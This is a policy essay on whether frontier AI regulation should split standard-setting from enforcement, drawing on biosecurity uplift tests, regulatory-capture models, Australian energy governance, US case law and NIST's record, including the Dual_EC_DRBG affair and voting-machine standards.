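# Separating standard-setting from enforcement in the technical regulation of frontier AI

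## What are standard-setting and enforcement, and how can they be divided?

Governments control many dangerous products through technical standards. A technical standard is a written specification of what a company must measure, achieve or do, precise enough for someone else to check compliance. Standard-setting means drafting, approving and revising these specifications. Enforcement means investigating breaches and imposing consequences such as fines, orders, recalls or bans. The arrangement is integrated if one institution does both, and separated if one institution sets the standards and another enforces them.

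Legislators in Europe and the United States are now deciding whether to combine or separate standard-setting and enforcement for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the few companies (frontier developers) that train them. The choice is hard because industry may steer a regulator or standards body towards its own interests (regulatory capture), and because many of the people who understand the models best work for the companies that sell them. Expertise is therefore scarce, both for writing good rules and for noticing when a company breaks them.

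*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, was an early overview of the subject. It defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition included models that only might have such capabilities because many of the proposed safeguards apply before anyone knows what a new model can do. The paper conceded that the definition was too loose for a statute and suggested the amount of computing power used in training as a first filter. It argued that regulation needed at least three building blocks: processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are building,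 and mechanisms to secure compliance, ranging from voluntary certification to fines and licences. It took no position on which agency should hold the enforcement powers, though it called this "a very important question".

Two of the 24 have since written about the subject again. Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* splits governance into standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies do so, which is close to writing, enforcing and verifying. Brundage's "standards" are broader than technical standards, though, and include things that are still too hard to specify precisely. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) argues that most of the AI debate has been about the content of rules and has neglected the institutions that generate and implement them.

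### Six jobs, worked through one rule

Standard-setting and enforcement cover at least six jobs: writing a standard, giving it legal force, verifying compliance, enforcing the standard, judging disputes and revising the standard. These jobs call for different skills and legal powers, and one institution need not do them all. For example, if a law required developers to test, before releasing a frontier model, how much the model helps people make biological weapons, one institution could write the testing standard and another could verify compliance.

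This duty needs a test that specifies who is being helped, what the help is compared with, and how much is too much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, sets out what the writer of such a test must settle in advance. ("Uplift" means the extra capability a person gains from a model, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The framework defines a novice in biology as someone who has completed at least one college-level life-science course but not an undergraduate major or minor. The scenarios are attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties. Some participants plan with the model and others with only a search engine, and experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. The model gives "material"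 uplift if the difference between the groups is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

Each of these choices can change the verdict. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory and gave half of them AI models as well as the internet. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices at a computer instead and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different things, but a developer would much prefer to be assessed by the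 first kind of test.

The pass mark matters as much as the tasks. Only four people with AI and five without finished the laboratory sequence, so the result is very uncertain. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for a typical task was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. On the same data, a standard that fails a model only on proof of significant uplift would have passed these models, while one that passes a model only when the trial rules out a doubling would have failed them. Choosing the pass mark is partly a technical question and partly a decision about how much risk the public should bear. A committee of specialists writing the standard can easily overlook the second part, whether the committee belongs to a government laboratory, a private standards body or the developers themselves.

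A finished protocol binds nobody until a legislature, or an agency acting under powers that a legislature gave it, makes following it a legal duty. The main constraint on this step is legal authority rather than expertise in biology.

Then somebody has to verify compliance by running the test or auditing it. Running it can take substantial resources; the laboratory trial, for example, required 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a fully equipped biosafety laboratory, and assessors who did not know which participants had used AI. The participants worked with models whose safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, were off, so an outside verifier would probably need the developer's cooperation to repeat the trial. The sessions ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February, by which time a developer could have released a successor model. The developer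 could run the test itself and declare the result. Alternatively, the test could be run by a public laboratory, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing and standards office, or by a licensed private assessor, known as an independent verification organisation (IVO).

Enforcement begins when a developer skips the test or runs it improperly. Anderljung and colleagues list the powers an enforcer may want: to demand information, inspect sites, require audits, publish the names of offenders, impose fines and revoke licences. An investigator can prove from the paperwork that a test was skipped. Proving that a test was run improperly is harder, because the investigator has to judge whether the developer recruited participants too inexpert to benefit from the model's help or made too little effort to elicit the model's knowledge. An enforcer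 that employed lawyers but no biologists would miss these flaws.

The developer may disagree. It might argue that its participants were genuine novices, or that giving the model to a few business customers was not a "release". Someone other than the investigator should decide such disputes. Under the U.S. Code's provisions on electricity grid reliability, a private reliability organisation may fine a power company only after giving it notice and the opportunity for a hearing. The fine can take effect no earlier than the 31st day after the organisation files it with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, which may uphold, change or cancel it. For AI, the decision-maker could equally be a tribunal or an ordinary court.

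Revision comes last. The laboratory trial measured the models of mid-2025, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September 2026, already reports work in which newer models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. A test that was adequate for one generation of models may be too easy or irrelevant for the next. Whoever revises a standard needs to know how models have changed and how developers have been getting around the existing text. Verifiers and enforcers learn about these workarounds first, so if they are separate from the standard-setter, they need a way to pass that knowledge on.

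### Four ways to share the work

The table applies four common arrangements to the biological-weapons test.

| Arrangement | Who writes and revises the test | Who acts against a developer that skips it |
|---|---|---|
| One agency does both jobs | A new AI regulator with its own scientists | The same regulator |
| Two public bodies share them | A technical office such as CAISI | A different agency, or a state attorney general |
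| A private body writes, a public one enforces | A committee of companies, biologists and other interested parties | A government regulator |
| A supervised industry body does both | An organisation that developers fund and join | The same organisation, with a government agency above it |

The first and fourth arrangements are integrated, and the second and third are separated. Committees in the third usually produce consensus standards, which companies, experts and other interested parties agree on under fixed procedures. Medical device regulation and European product law both rely on these standards. The fourth uses a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), such as FINRA for American brokers.

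Arrangements described as integrated or separated vary widely. In electricity, which has an integrated arrangement on its face, the reliability organisation writes the standards and punishes breaches, but FERC decides whether a standard takes effect, hears challenges to fines and can impose fines of its own. Two of the six jobs, giving standards legal force and judging disputes, therefore sit largely with a public authority. The organisation must also show that it is independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid. A separated arrangement can leave the enforcer with very little say. If a private committee writes the biological test and the regulator must adopt it unchanged, the committee in effect decides what the regulator can punish. Much depends on whether a public authority holds a reserve power, meaning the power to reject, send back, replace or override another body's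 standard.

### How an outside standard becomes binding

Legal systems have several ways to adopt a standard that somebody else wrote. These differ in how strongly they bind the company and how much control the state keeps.

Incorporation by reference is the bluntest of these methods. A US agency cites an outside standard in a regulation, and the standard then has "the force and effect of law", as the National Archives put it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) requires that the agency identify the exact edition, that the text be reasonably available to the people it affects, and that the Director of the Federal Register approve the citation. The approval covers only that edition, so if the private body later improves its standard, the old version remains the law until the agency publishes a notice and amends its regulation. This is a serious drawback for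 a biological test that has to keep up with new models, but it also prevents a private committee from quietly rewriting the law.

A regulator can recognise a standard without making it mandatory. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may recognise all, part or none of a consensus standard for medical devices, as the FDA's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment* explains. A manufacturer may then declare that its device conforms to the recognised standard, and usually submits less test evidence if it does. It may instead demonstrate safety in some other way, unless a regulation has incorporated the standard. The freedom to recognise only part of a standard is a useful reserve power. An AI regulator that had it could accept a committee's rules for recruiting participants but reject a pass mark it thought too lenient.

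The European Union usually relies on a presumption of compliance. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a harmonised standard, reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirement unless they can prove otherwise, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Article 40 of the EU AI Act applies this presumption to high-risk systems and general-purpose AI models, but only for the obligations the standard covers. The presumption makes careful drafting more important, because a developer that had passed a weak but officially cited biological test would enter any dispute presumed compliant.

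The fourth route is approval, as in electricity. The reliability organisation files each proposed standard with FERC, which may approve it if it finds the standard just, reasonable and in the public interest. FERC must give "due weight" to the organisation's technical expertise, but may not defer to it on how a standard affects competition. FERC must send back any standard it disapproves, and it may order the organisation to produce one on a specific matter. The statute does not provide for FERC to draft the text itself. Once approved, a standard binds every owner, operator and user of the bulk grid, with no alternative way to comply.

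### Why a company's own framework is different

Frontier developers already have written safety rules of a sort, called safety frameworks. A safety framework is a published document on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen companies at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul promised to do so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts at least twelve companies that now have one.

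Unlike with an external standard, the company bound by the framework also wrote it and can change it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework of the AI company Anthropic, five of them since February 2026. Frequent revision may well be sensible in a field that moves this fast, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a change reflects new knowledge or commercial convenience, and no public authority has to agree to it.

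Company safety frameworks also differ from technical standards in their wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve frameworks and found that most of the companies attach phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" to significant steps such as pausing development. Nobody can check compliance with a sentence like that, so it falls short of a technical standard. The study also scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best 34%. Those are demanding comparisons for a young industry, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would still reach only 54%. Some companies have since published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety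 Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

A company that writes its own rules also chooses its own tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam, the company's new model, helps novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial compared Beam with another company's model, Kimi K3, whereas Gupta and colleagues would have compared it with public tools such as a search engine. The comparison with Kimi K3 is a reasonable way to test whether releasing Beam adds to the existing danger, but it would not reveal how much help both models give. Reflection is open about the trial's limits, including the lack of any laboratory validation, and treats it as one piece of evidence among several. Still, if another developer chose a different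 baseline, nobody could compare the two results.

Legislation can give a framework legal force without changing who writes it. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Under such a law, a developer that skipped the biological-weapons test could be fined if it had promised to run the test before every release, but would be much harder to fine if it had promised only to consider it.

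## What are the arguments for separating the two jobs and for keeping them together?

Even when somebody other than the company writes the rules, legislators still have to decide whether the same body should investigate and punish. Australian electricity regulation is a useful example because it separates rule-making from enforcement unusually cleanly. Since 2005, the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) has written the rules on what network companies may charge, and another public body, the Australian Energy Regulator (AER), has applied them. Mountain (2015), in *Bifurcation in the economic regulation of network service providers*, a critical paper for a consumer advocacy group, knew of no other country that divided the price regulation of utilities this way. Regulating prices differs from regulating safety, so the lessons need some care, but two decades of complaints and defences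 show what people think such a split does.

### Skill, insulation and credibility

The AEMC's chief executive told a Senate inquiry that making rules and applying them are separate because they require different analysis, knowledge and skill. Mountain reasonably found this unconvincing, since one agency can employ both biologists and lawyers.

The argument for separation is stronger where the two jobs conflict. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont 2000), a survey of the economics of using several regulators, describes a model by Dewatripont and Tirole. In the model, an official whose reward depends on the final decision stops looking after finding enough evidence for one side, because evidence for the other side could only undo the case. Two officials find more evidence if each searches for only one side. An agency that prosecutes AI developers might similarly come to prefer tests that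 produce clear violations over tests that measure danger well.

Separation also stops an enforcer from changing the rules to suit a case. Suppose an agency has accused a developer of running the biological-weapons test with participants too inexpert to benefit from the model. If the agency also controls the definition of a novice, it has an interest in reading the definition narrowly and then rewriting it to match. Peter Nicholas, a government solicitor whom Mountain quotes, saw the Australian split as a "separation of powers" that addressed fears of regulatory creep, the gradual expansion of an agency's reach without a vote in parliament. Political pressure is another reason to separate the jobs. Ministers and presidents take an interest in which companies an enforcer pursues, and the pass mark for a dangerous capability should not change because the government likes or dislikes a developer.

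Companies often like separation too. Energy Networks Australia, which represents the regulated network companies, says it makes regulation transparent and predictable. This matters to them because their assets can last 50 years and financing costs make up 50 to 70 per cent of the network charge. The official *Review of governance arrangements for Australian energy markets* found the division of functions "fundamentally sound" in 2015, and the Australian Energy Regulator also saw no need for fundamental change.

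These endorsements carry some weight, but all except the official review come from the regulated companies or from one of the bodies running the system. Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies support an arrangement because it is fair or because it is generous to them. Mountain suspected that this one was generous. People involved in the original negotiations said that state governments, which owned many of the networks, thought the regulator was too friendly to consumers and wanted a rule-maker they could control to restrain it. Mountain admits this is hearsay, though the ministers' 2003 report on the reform did use the word "investment" 23 times. If the story is right, the split was a way for the industry's owners to influence its regulation.

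### Why two regulators can be harder to bribe than one

Supporters of separation usually hope that an industry will find two bodies harder to capture than one. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, worked out when this is true. In their model, a firm has private information about several parts of its business, and the government hires regulators to uncover it. A regulator may hide what it finds in return for a bribe. A single regulator that monitors everything knows exactly how much its silence is worth to the firm. When two regulators each monitor only a part, neither knows this, because the value of its silence also depends on what the other has found. To be sure that the firm will accept its offer, a regulator must therefore ask for a smaller bribe, so the government can keep it honest with a smaller reward.

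Laffont's survey includes a simpler version, written with Mathieu Meleu, that is easy to follow with numbers.

1. A firm's costs are either low or high, and the government does not know which. A low-cost firm can pretend that its costs are high and charge more. Say the pretence is worth 100 to the firm, and that it could pass the whole sum on as a bribe.
2. There are two methods of inspection. Each either proves that costs are low or finds nothing. A regulator can hide a proof but cannot forge one. Suppose that, when costs really are low, each method succeeds half the time, independently of the other. Then both succeed 25% of the time, exactly one succeeds 50% of the time, and neither succeeds in the remaining 25%.
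3. A single regulator using both methods has proof 75% of the time. The firm would pay up to 100 for silence, so the government must offer 100 for the proof. The expected cost of honesty is 75.
4. Now give each method to a different regulator. A regulator with proof does not know whether the other one has it too. If the other reports it, silence is worthless and the firm will pay nothing. The government therefore needs to pay 100 only when exactly one regulator reports, and the expected cost falls to 50.

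The saving comes entirely from the 25% of cases in which both regulators hold the proof. In the full model, a government worried about bribery makes high-cost firms produce less than they should, because this reduces what other firms gain by pretending to have high costs. Having two regulators also lets the government cut that output by less.

The result depends on several assumptions. The most important is that the regulators do not collude with each other, an assumption Laffont calls the major weakness of this whole family of arguments. If they compare findings before approaching the firm, they can coordinate their demands, and the cost of honesty returns to 75. In the simplified version, their methods must also overlap, because two regulators who can never find the same proof do not threaten each other's deals. The government must be able to reward individual findings, which few civil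 services do. A second regulator also costs money. Laffont and Meleu also cite an argument that specialised regulators are easier to corrupt than general ones, which would reduce the gain.

The model is also hard to apply to AI standards because both of its regulators are monitors and neither writes a standard. It therefore supports having two bodies that can test a frontier AI model more than it supports separating the author of the test from the enforcer. A technical office that ran its own evaluations would serve as a second monitor, but a committee that only votes on the text of a standard would not.

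*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) is closer to safety regulation. It models a firm deciding whether to take costly precautions. One monitor may inspect the firm before any accident, and another may investigate afterwards, both looking for the same fact. If a single agency does both, the firm can spread its bribes over the two occasions, which the model assumes is cheaper than paying one large bribe. If the monitors are separate, bribing the inspector becomes risky, because the investigator may later discover both the carelessness and the bribe. Canada's Department of Transport once set aviation safety standards, ran airports and air traffic control, enforced its own regulations and analysed the industry's safety failures. Concern about its independence led the government to create a separate accident investigation board. An independent investigator of AI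 incidents would bring the same benefit whether or not one agency both wrote and enforced the standards.

### A capture calculation

Rough arithmetic shows why the details of a split matter. Suppose, for illustration, that industry has a 30% chance of capturing any given body, and that a failure means a dangerous model reaches the public and nobody acts. An integrated agency then fails 30% of the time.

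Now suppose two bodies share the work, and each independently has the same 30% chance of capture. If one lax body is enough to cause a failure, the system fails with probability 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If both must be lax, it fails with probability 0.3², or 9%. Laffont's survey uses the same two formulas, p(2 − p) and p², for honest officials who make mistakes.

Separating standard-writing from enforcement normally produces the 51% chance of failure, because both jobs must be done well. An honest enforcer has nothing to enforce if the test is weak, and a strong test achieves little if the enforcer ignores breaches. Legislators who only separate the jobs therefore make failure more likely.

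A reserve power and public exposure can bring the number down. Let r be the chance that an honest enforcer uses a reserve power to block or replace a weak standard from a captured writer, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can with American accounting standards. Let e be the chance that an honest writer notices a captured enforcer's laxity and exposes it effectively enough to force action. Each of these mixed situations arises 21% of the time, so the probability of failure is

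0.09 + 0.21(1 − r) + 0.21(1 − e).

The chance that the separated system fails depends on r, the chance that the reserve power works, and e, the chance that exposure corrects lax enforcement. The system fails 51% of the time if both are 0 and 9% of the time if both are 1. If r is 80% and e is 50%, it fails about 24% of the time, which is modestly better than the integrated agency's 30%. Separation reduces the risk of failure only if r + e is greater than 1, whatever the chance of capture. A perfect reserve power with no check on lax enforcement therefore only matches the integrated agency.

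These are chances that the safeguards work in practice, which can be much lower than the statute suggests. An enforcer with no biologists might have full legal power to reject a weak biological test and still have an r close to zero, because it could not tell that the test was weak. Exposure needs someone who is watching and understands what they see. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) analyses public hearings at which advocacy groups can alter a rule proposed by a regulator that leans towards industry, and the value of the hearings depends on how effective those groups are. Exposure that would happen anyway is also not a benefit of separation. If journalists caught an integrated agency half the time, its failure rate would drop from 30% to 15%.

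The 9% figure depends heavily on the assumption that capture of one body is independent of capture of the other. The next table shows how the figure changes as the two become more correlated.

| Correlation | Fails if either body is lax | Fails only if both are lax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 40.5% | 19.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

At a correlation of 1, the second body adds nothing except its cost. Some correlation seems likely in AI, since both bodies would probably recruit from the same few companies. The AI Now Institute also lists other routes to capture, including lobbying, shared consultants, industry fees and dependence on companies' cloud computing. With a correlation of 0.5, the system with the 80% reserve power and 50% exposure fails 27% of the time, barely better than the single agency. Separate budgets and career paths matter more here than separate offices.

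Requiring two approvals also blocks more safe models. If each body independently blocks 10% of safe models by mistake, together they block 19%. In Laffont's survey, when officials are equally likely to make either kind of mistake, requiring both to agree is better if the expected harm from bad projects exceeds the expected benefit from good ones. That condition may well hold when the risk is that a model helps someone build biological weapons, but it would be much harder to defend for every minor defect in a chatbot.

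### What separation costs

The calculation leaves out how well the two bodies work when neither has been captured. Enforcers are the first to see how developers get around a standard, and a standard-setter that never has to prove a breach can easily write a requirement that nobody could prove was breached. For example, it might require developers to make a reasonable effort to draw out a model's biological knowledge without requiring them to keep logs of what they tried.

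The US Congress faced this choice when it designed workplace safety law in 1970. The House passed a bill under which an independent board would write the standards and the Secretary of Labor would only enforce them. The Senate dropped the board, and its version became law. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's account in *Martin v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1991), the Senate committee wanted one official to write the rules and make sure they worked. It also wanted Congress to know whom to hold accountable.

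Delay is another drawback of separation. Mountain's best evidence comes from how Britain and Australia changed their methods for estimating the borrowing costs that network companies may recover from customers. Ofgem, Britain's single energy regulator, proposed a new method in June 2010 and adopted it that October. In Australia, a group of large energy users proposed a change in August 2011. The AEMC consulted until November 2012 and then decided, in effect, to let the AER choose a method. The AER's own consultation ran into 2014 and produced a non-binding guideline. The first companies to submit plans under it, in New South Wales, rejected it. By the time Mountain wrote, the process had taken about four years, and the new method would not fully apply for another ten.

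The comparison makes Britain look a little faster than it was, because Ofgem's proposal came out of a review that had begun in early 2009. The AEMC also received about 200 submissions on this and related proposals, which would slow any agency down. But separating the two jobs did make Australia go through the same argument twice. A similar delay in AI would leave enforcers applying a test written for models several generations old.

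Two bodies can also blame each other. The Grattan Institute (2015), an Australian think tank, saw merit in separating rule-maker from enforcer and pointed to successful examples in sport and in the UK. But it attributed Australia's steep rises in network prices partly to neither body taking responsibility for them. Mountain adds that state energy ministers blamed the AER for high prices while keeping quiet about the profits their own networks made. The split cannot be the whole explanation, since privately owned networks under the same two bodies did much better than state-owned ones. In Senate committee evidence published in the Parliament of Australia's *Governance*, Mountain complained of a "deeply entrenched culture of blame-shifting", but mainly blamed the council of nine governments' energy ministers that oversees the system. That suggests a less drastic remedy than a merger, which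 is to make one identifiable minister or committee answer for the results of both bodies.

Finally, separation can leave problems that neither body deals with. The Energy Efficiency Council (2025) still warns of gaps and overlaps in Australian energy governance where coordination is weak. In AI, a developer might use a dangerous model heavily inside the company without releasing it. If the standard-setter had written tests only for releases, the enforcer would have no test to apply and might have no power to demand a new standard. An integrated agency that spotted the problem could start amending its own rule immediately, although it would still have to consult.

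### Who decides what a standard means?

Even a committee that drafts carefully won't anticipate every case. For example, Gupta and colleagues' definition of a novice would let a developer recruit people who took their only college life-science course 30 years ago, which might conflict with the purpose of the test. A single agency that writes and enforces the standard can issue an interpretation and defend it in court. If the two jobs belong to separate bodies, their interpretations may differ, and the developer will prefer the more lenient one.

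*Martin* is the leading American case on a related problem. Under the 1970 law, the Secretary of Labor writes and enforces workplace standards, while an independent commission judges disputes. An inspector found that CF&I Steel had given 28 workers loose respirators, and that some of them had breathed more coke-oven emissions than the limit allowed. The Secretary fined the company $10,000 under a rule requiring a "respiratory protection program". The commission cancelled the citation because, in its view, that rule required only training, and a different rule, which the Secretary had not cited, covered fit. An appeals court found the text ambiguous and deferred to the commission.

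The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that courts should defer to the Secretary's reading of the standards as long as it is reasonable. It reasoned that the Secretary had written the standards and so was better placed to reconstruct their purpose. As enforcer, the Secretary also saw far more problems than the commission, which heard only the small share of citations that employers contested. CF&I objected that a prosecutor would read the rules in its own favour. The Court replied that independent fact-finding and review of whether the reading was reasonable were enough protection.

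In *Martin*, both reasons for deference favoured the Secretary, who wrote and enforced the standards. If the two jobs are separated, the first reason favours the body that wrote the standard, because it knows the purpose, and the second just as clearly favours the enforcer, because it knows the cases. The U.S. Department of Justice, arguing for the Secretary, spoke of deference to the "promulgating entity", which would favour the writer, but the opinion does not rank the two reasons. The Court also stressed that its holding was narrow and said that Congress was free to divide these powers differently.

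The reasoning in *Martin* applies even less well when a private committee writes the standard. The Court treated the power to interpret a regulation as part of the lawmaking power that Congress had delegated to the agency. A private committee has no such power. If an agency incorporates the committee's test by reference, the agency is the legal author of the rule, but it did not write the text and may know little about why the committee chose one college course rather than two. It would have the authority to interpret the rule but lack the knowledge that made deference sensible in *Martin*.

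American courts have also become less deferential to agencies since 1991. The D.C. Circuit (1989) had favoured the Secretary over a similar commission in mine safety, but that dispute was about the wording of a statute. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the rule that courts defer to agencies on ambiguous statutes. *Martin* was about regulations, and for those *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) kept deference but limited it to genuine ambiguity and to readings that draw on the agency's expertise. The AI Now Institute therefore advises legislators to give any new AI agency express power to interpret its statute. If the two jobs are separated, legislators would also have to say which body has the power to interpret the technical standards.

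One workable rule would require the enforcer to ask the standard-setter for a published interpretation of a standard before bringing a case. If the standard-setter missed a set deadline, the enforcer could rely on its own interpretation. The enforcer would learn the standard's purpose, the standard-setter would learn about the cases, and developers would get fair warning. The Court in *Martin* noted that regulated parties may lack such warning when an agency first announces an interpretation in a citation. But a captured standard-setter could quietly block a case by interpreting the standard leniently, so the enforcer's reserve power would need to cover interpretations as well as the standards themselves.

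## What does NIST show about a standards body that cannot enforce?

For more than a century, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, has written standards for others to enforce. It began in 1901 by maintaining the country's official weights and measures, and now also works on subjects such as fire safety, cryptography and AI. NIST employs scientists and engineers rather than inspectors, and with minor exceptions it can't order a company to do anything or fine one that ignores its advice. CAISI is one of its offices, so NIST's record is the most direct American evidence on whether separating standard-setting from enforcement could work for frontier AI.

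A company that tells a regulator about a weakness in its product may be supplying evidence for a later fine. Telling NIST is much less risky, and it also brings technical help, an early look at future standards and a chance to influence them. When President Obama asked NIST in 2013 to write a cybersecurity framework for critical infrastructure, companies helped draft it in public workshops, and many adopted it voluntarily. But companies still have reason to lobby a body without enforcement powers, especially if someone else is likely to make its standards compulsory.

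### How other institutions make NIST's standards binding

Congress has gone furthest in making NIST's work binding for the federal government's own computers. Under the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, revised in 2014, NIST drafts Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) and the Secretary of Commerce makes them compulsory for federal agencies. The White House budget office oversees compliance, the Department of Homeland Security can issue binding directives, and inspectors general or outside auditors evaluate each agency every year. National security systems follow separate rules.

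FIPS 140, the standard for hardware and software that encrypts data, also affects private companies. NIST issued versions in 1994, 2001 and 2019. A manufacturer pays a NIST-accredited private laboratory to test its product. The laboratory sends its report to NIST and the Canadian government's cybersecurity centre, which jointly decide whether to issue a certificate. Federal agencies must treat data encrypted by an uncertified product as unencrypted. A manufacturer without a certificate therefore loses federal sales, although NIST has not punished it.

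Many defence contracts require the contractor to follow NIST's security controls. A contractor that falsely claims to do so may have defrauded the government, and the Department of Justice can seek a penalty. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024 to settle allegations of this kind, without admitting liability. NIST wrote the controls but didn't have to investigate the university or negotiate with its lawyers.

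Validation has been slow, however. Products have often waited more than a year for a FIPS 140 certificate, and a certificate covers only the version the laboratory tested. A company that finds a flaw may have to choose between fixing it quickly and keeping its certification. Frontier developers change their models far more often than most manufacturers change an encryption chip, so a similar scheme for AI would need a quick way to approve small changes.

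### When the standard itself was the weakness

NIST's worst failure concerned Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that keep encryption keys secret. NIST published it in 2006 as one of four approved generators. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had promoted it. By law NIST must consult the NSA on such standards.

The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number means adding the point to itself that many times, which is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse.

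1. The generator holds a secret number, r.
2. It calculates rQ and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate as the random number.
3. It calculates rP and uses that point's horizontal coordinate to set up the next round.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. The output omits only 16 bits of the coordinate, so they can recover rQ by trying all 65,536 possibilities. Multiplying by d gives d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP, the secret behind the next round. They can then predict every later output, including encryption keys, while the output looks normal to anyone who does not know d.

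Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained this publicly in August 2007. They accused no one, because they could not tell whether anyone knew d. The standard described how to generate fresh points, but a product seeking FIPS validation had to use the published ones. The laboratories tested whether a product followed the standard, not whether the standard was safe, so they could do their job perfectly and still certify a product with the weakness.

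NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG for six more years. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and *The New York Times* linked this to the 2006 publication. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator. It dropped the generator from a draft revision in April 2014 and published the final revision without it in June 2015. Meanwhile, Reuters reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million from the NSA in a deal that made the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA holds the secret number d.

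A panel of seven outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, reviewed the affair for NIST's advisory committee in July 2014. Records released for the review showed that, before NIST published the standard, one of its cryptographers had asked where Q came from. The cryptographer was told that the NSA had ruled out generating Q in a way that would have removed the suspicion, and did not want the matter discussed. The panel concluded that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, develop standards more openly, and make sure it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

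The affair fits the earlier calculation about separated bodies uncomfortably well. Outsiders exposed the weakness in 2007, but this had no effect until it became a scandal. The Secretary of Commerce and the President had formal authority over federal standards but could make little use of it without independent expertise. The weakness also caused trouble beyond the NSA. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q with one that would let an intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

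### Voting machines and the cost of an absent adopter

The Help America Vote Act of 2002, passed after the disputed presidential election of 2000, divides the work of setting voting machine standards between NIST and the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a separate federal agency with four commissioners. A committee chaired by NIST's director and supported by NIST's staff recommends technical guidelines, and the EAC decides whether to adopt them. The EAC also certifies machines after accredited laboratories have tested them, and can withdraw certification. The guidelines are voluntary at federal level, but most states use them or the certification programme in some way, and some states won't buy an uncertified machine.

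| Version | EAC decision | First certified machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Adopted December 2005 | February 2009 |
| Full rewrite, delivered August 2007 | Never adopted as a whole | None |
| 1.1 | Adopted March 2015 | Little used, because older designs could stay on 1.0 |
| 2.0 | Adopted February 2021 | July 2025 |

The delay came mainly from adoption rather than drafting. NIST's committee produced the recommendations for version 1.0 in about nine months and had a full rewrite ready in 2007. But adoption requires the votes of three commissioners, and the EAC had fewer than that from December 2010 until early 2015. It lost its quorum again for most of a year from March 2018. More than 13 years passed between the 2007 rewrite and the adoption of version 2.0.

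The delay continued after adoption because laboratories needed test methods and new accreditation, which they obtained only in late 2022, and manufacturers had to design machines to meet the standard. The first certified machine came nearly four and a half years after version 2.0. Some of that time was probably unavoidable for equipment that counties keep for a decade or more. For frontier AI, legislators could avoid the quorum problem by letting a standard take effect automatically unless the adopting agency rejected it by a deadline.

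### A voluntary framework that state laws borrowed

NIST's best-known work on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress requested in a January 2021 law and NIST published in January 2023. It advises organisations on how to govern, map, measure and manage AI risks. A July 2024 supplement covers generative AI. The framework suits many kinds of organisation because it leaves them to decide how much risk is acceptable. For the same reason, it is not a technical standard. An auditor could use it to check whether a developer had considered biological misuse, but not to decide whether a model passed or failed.

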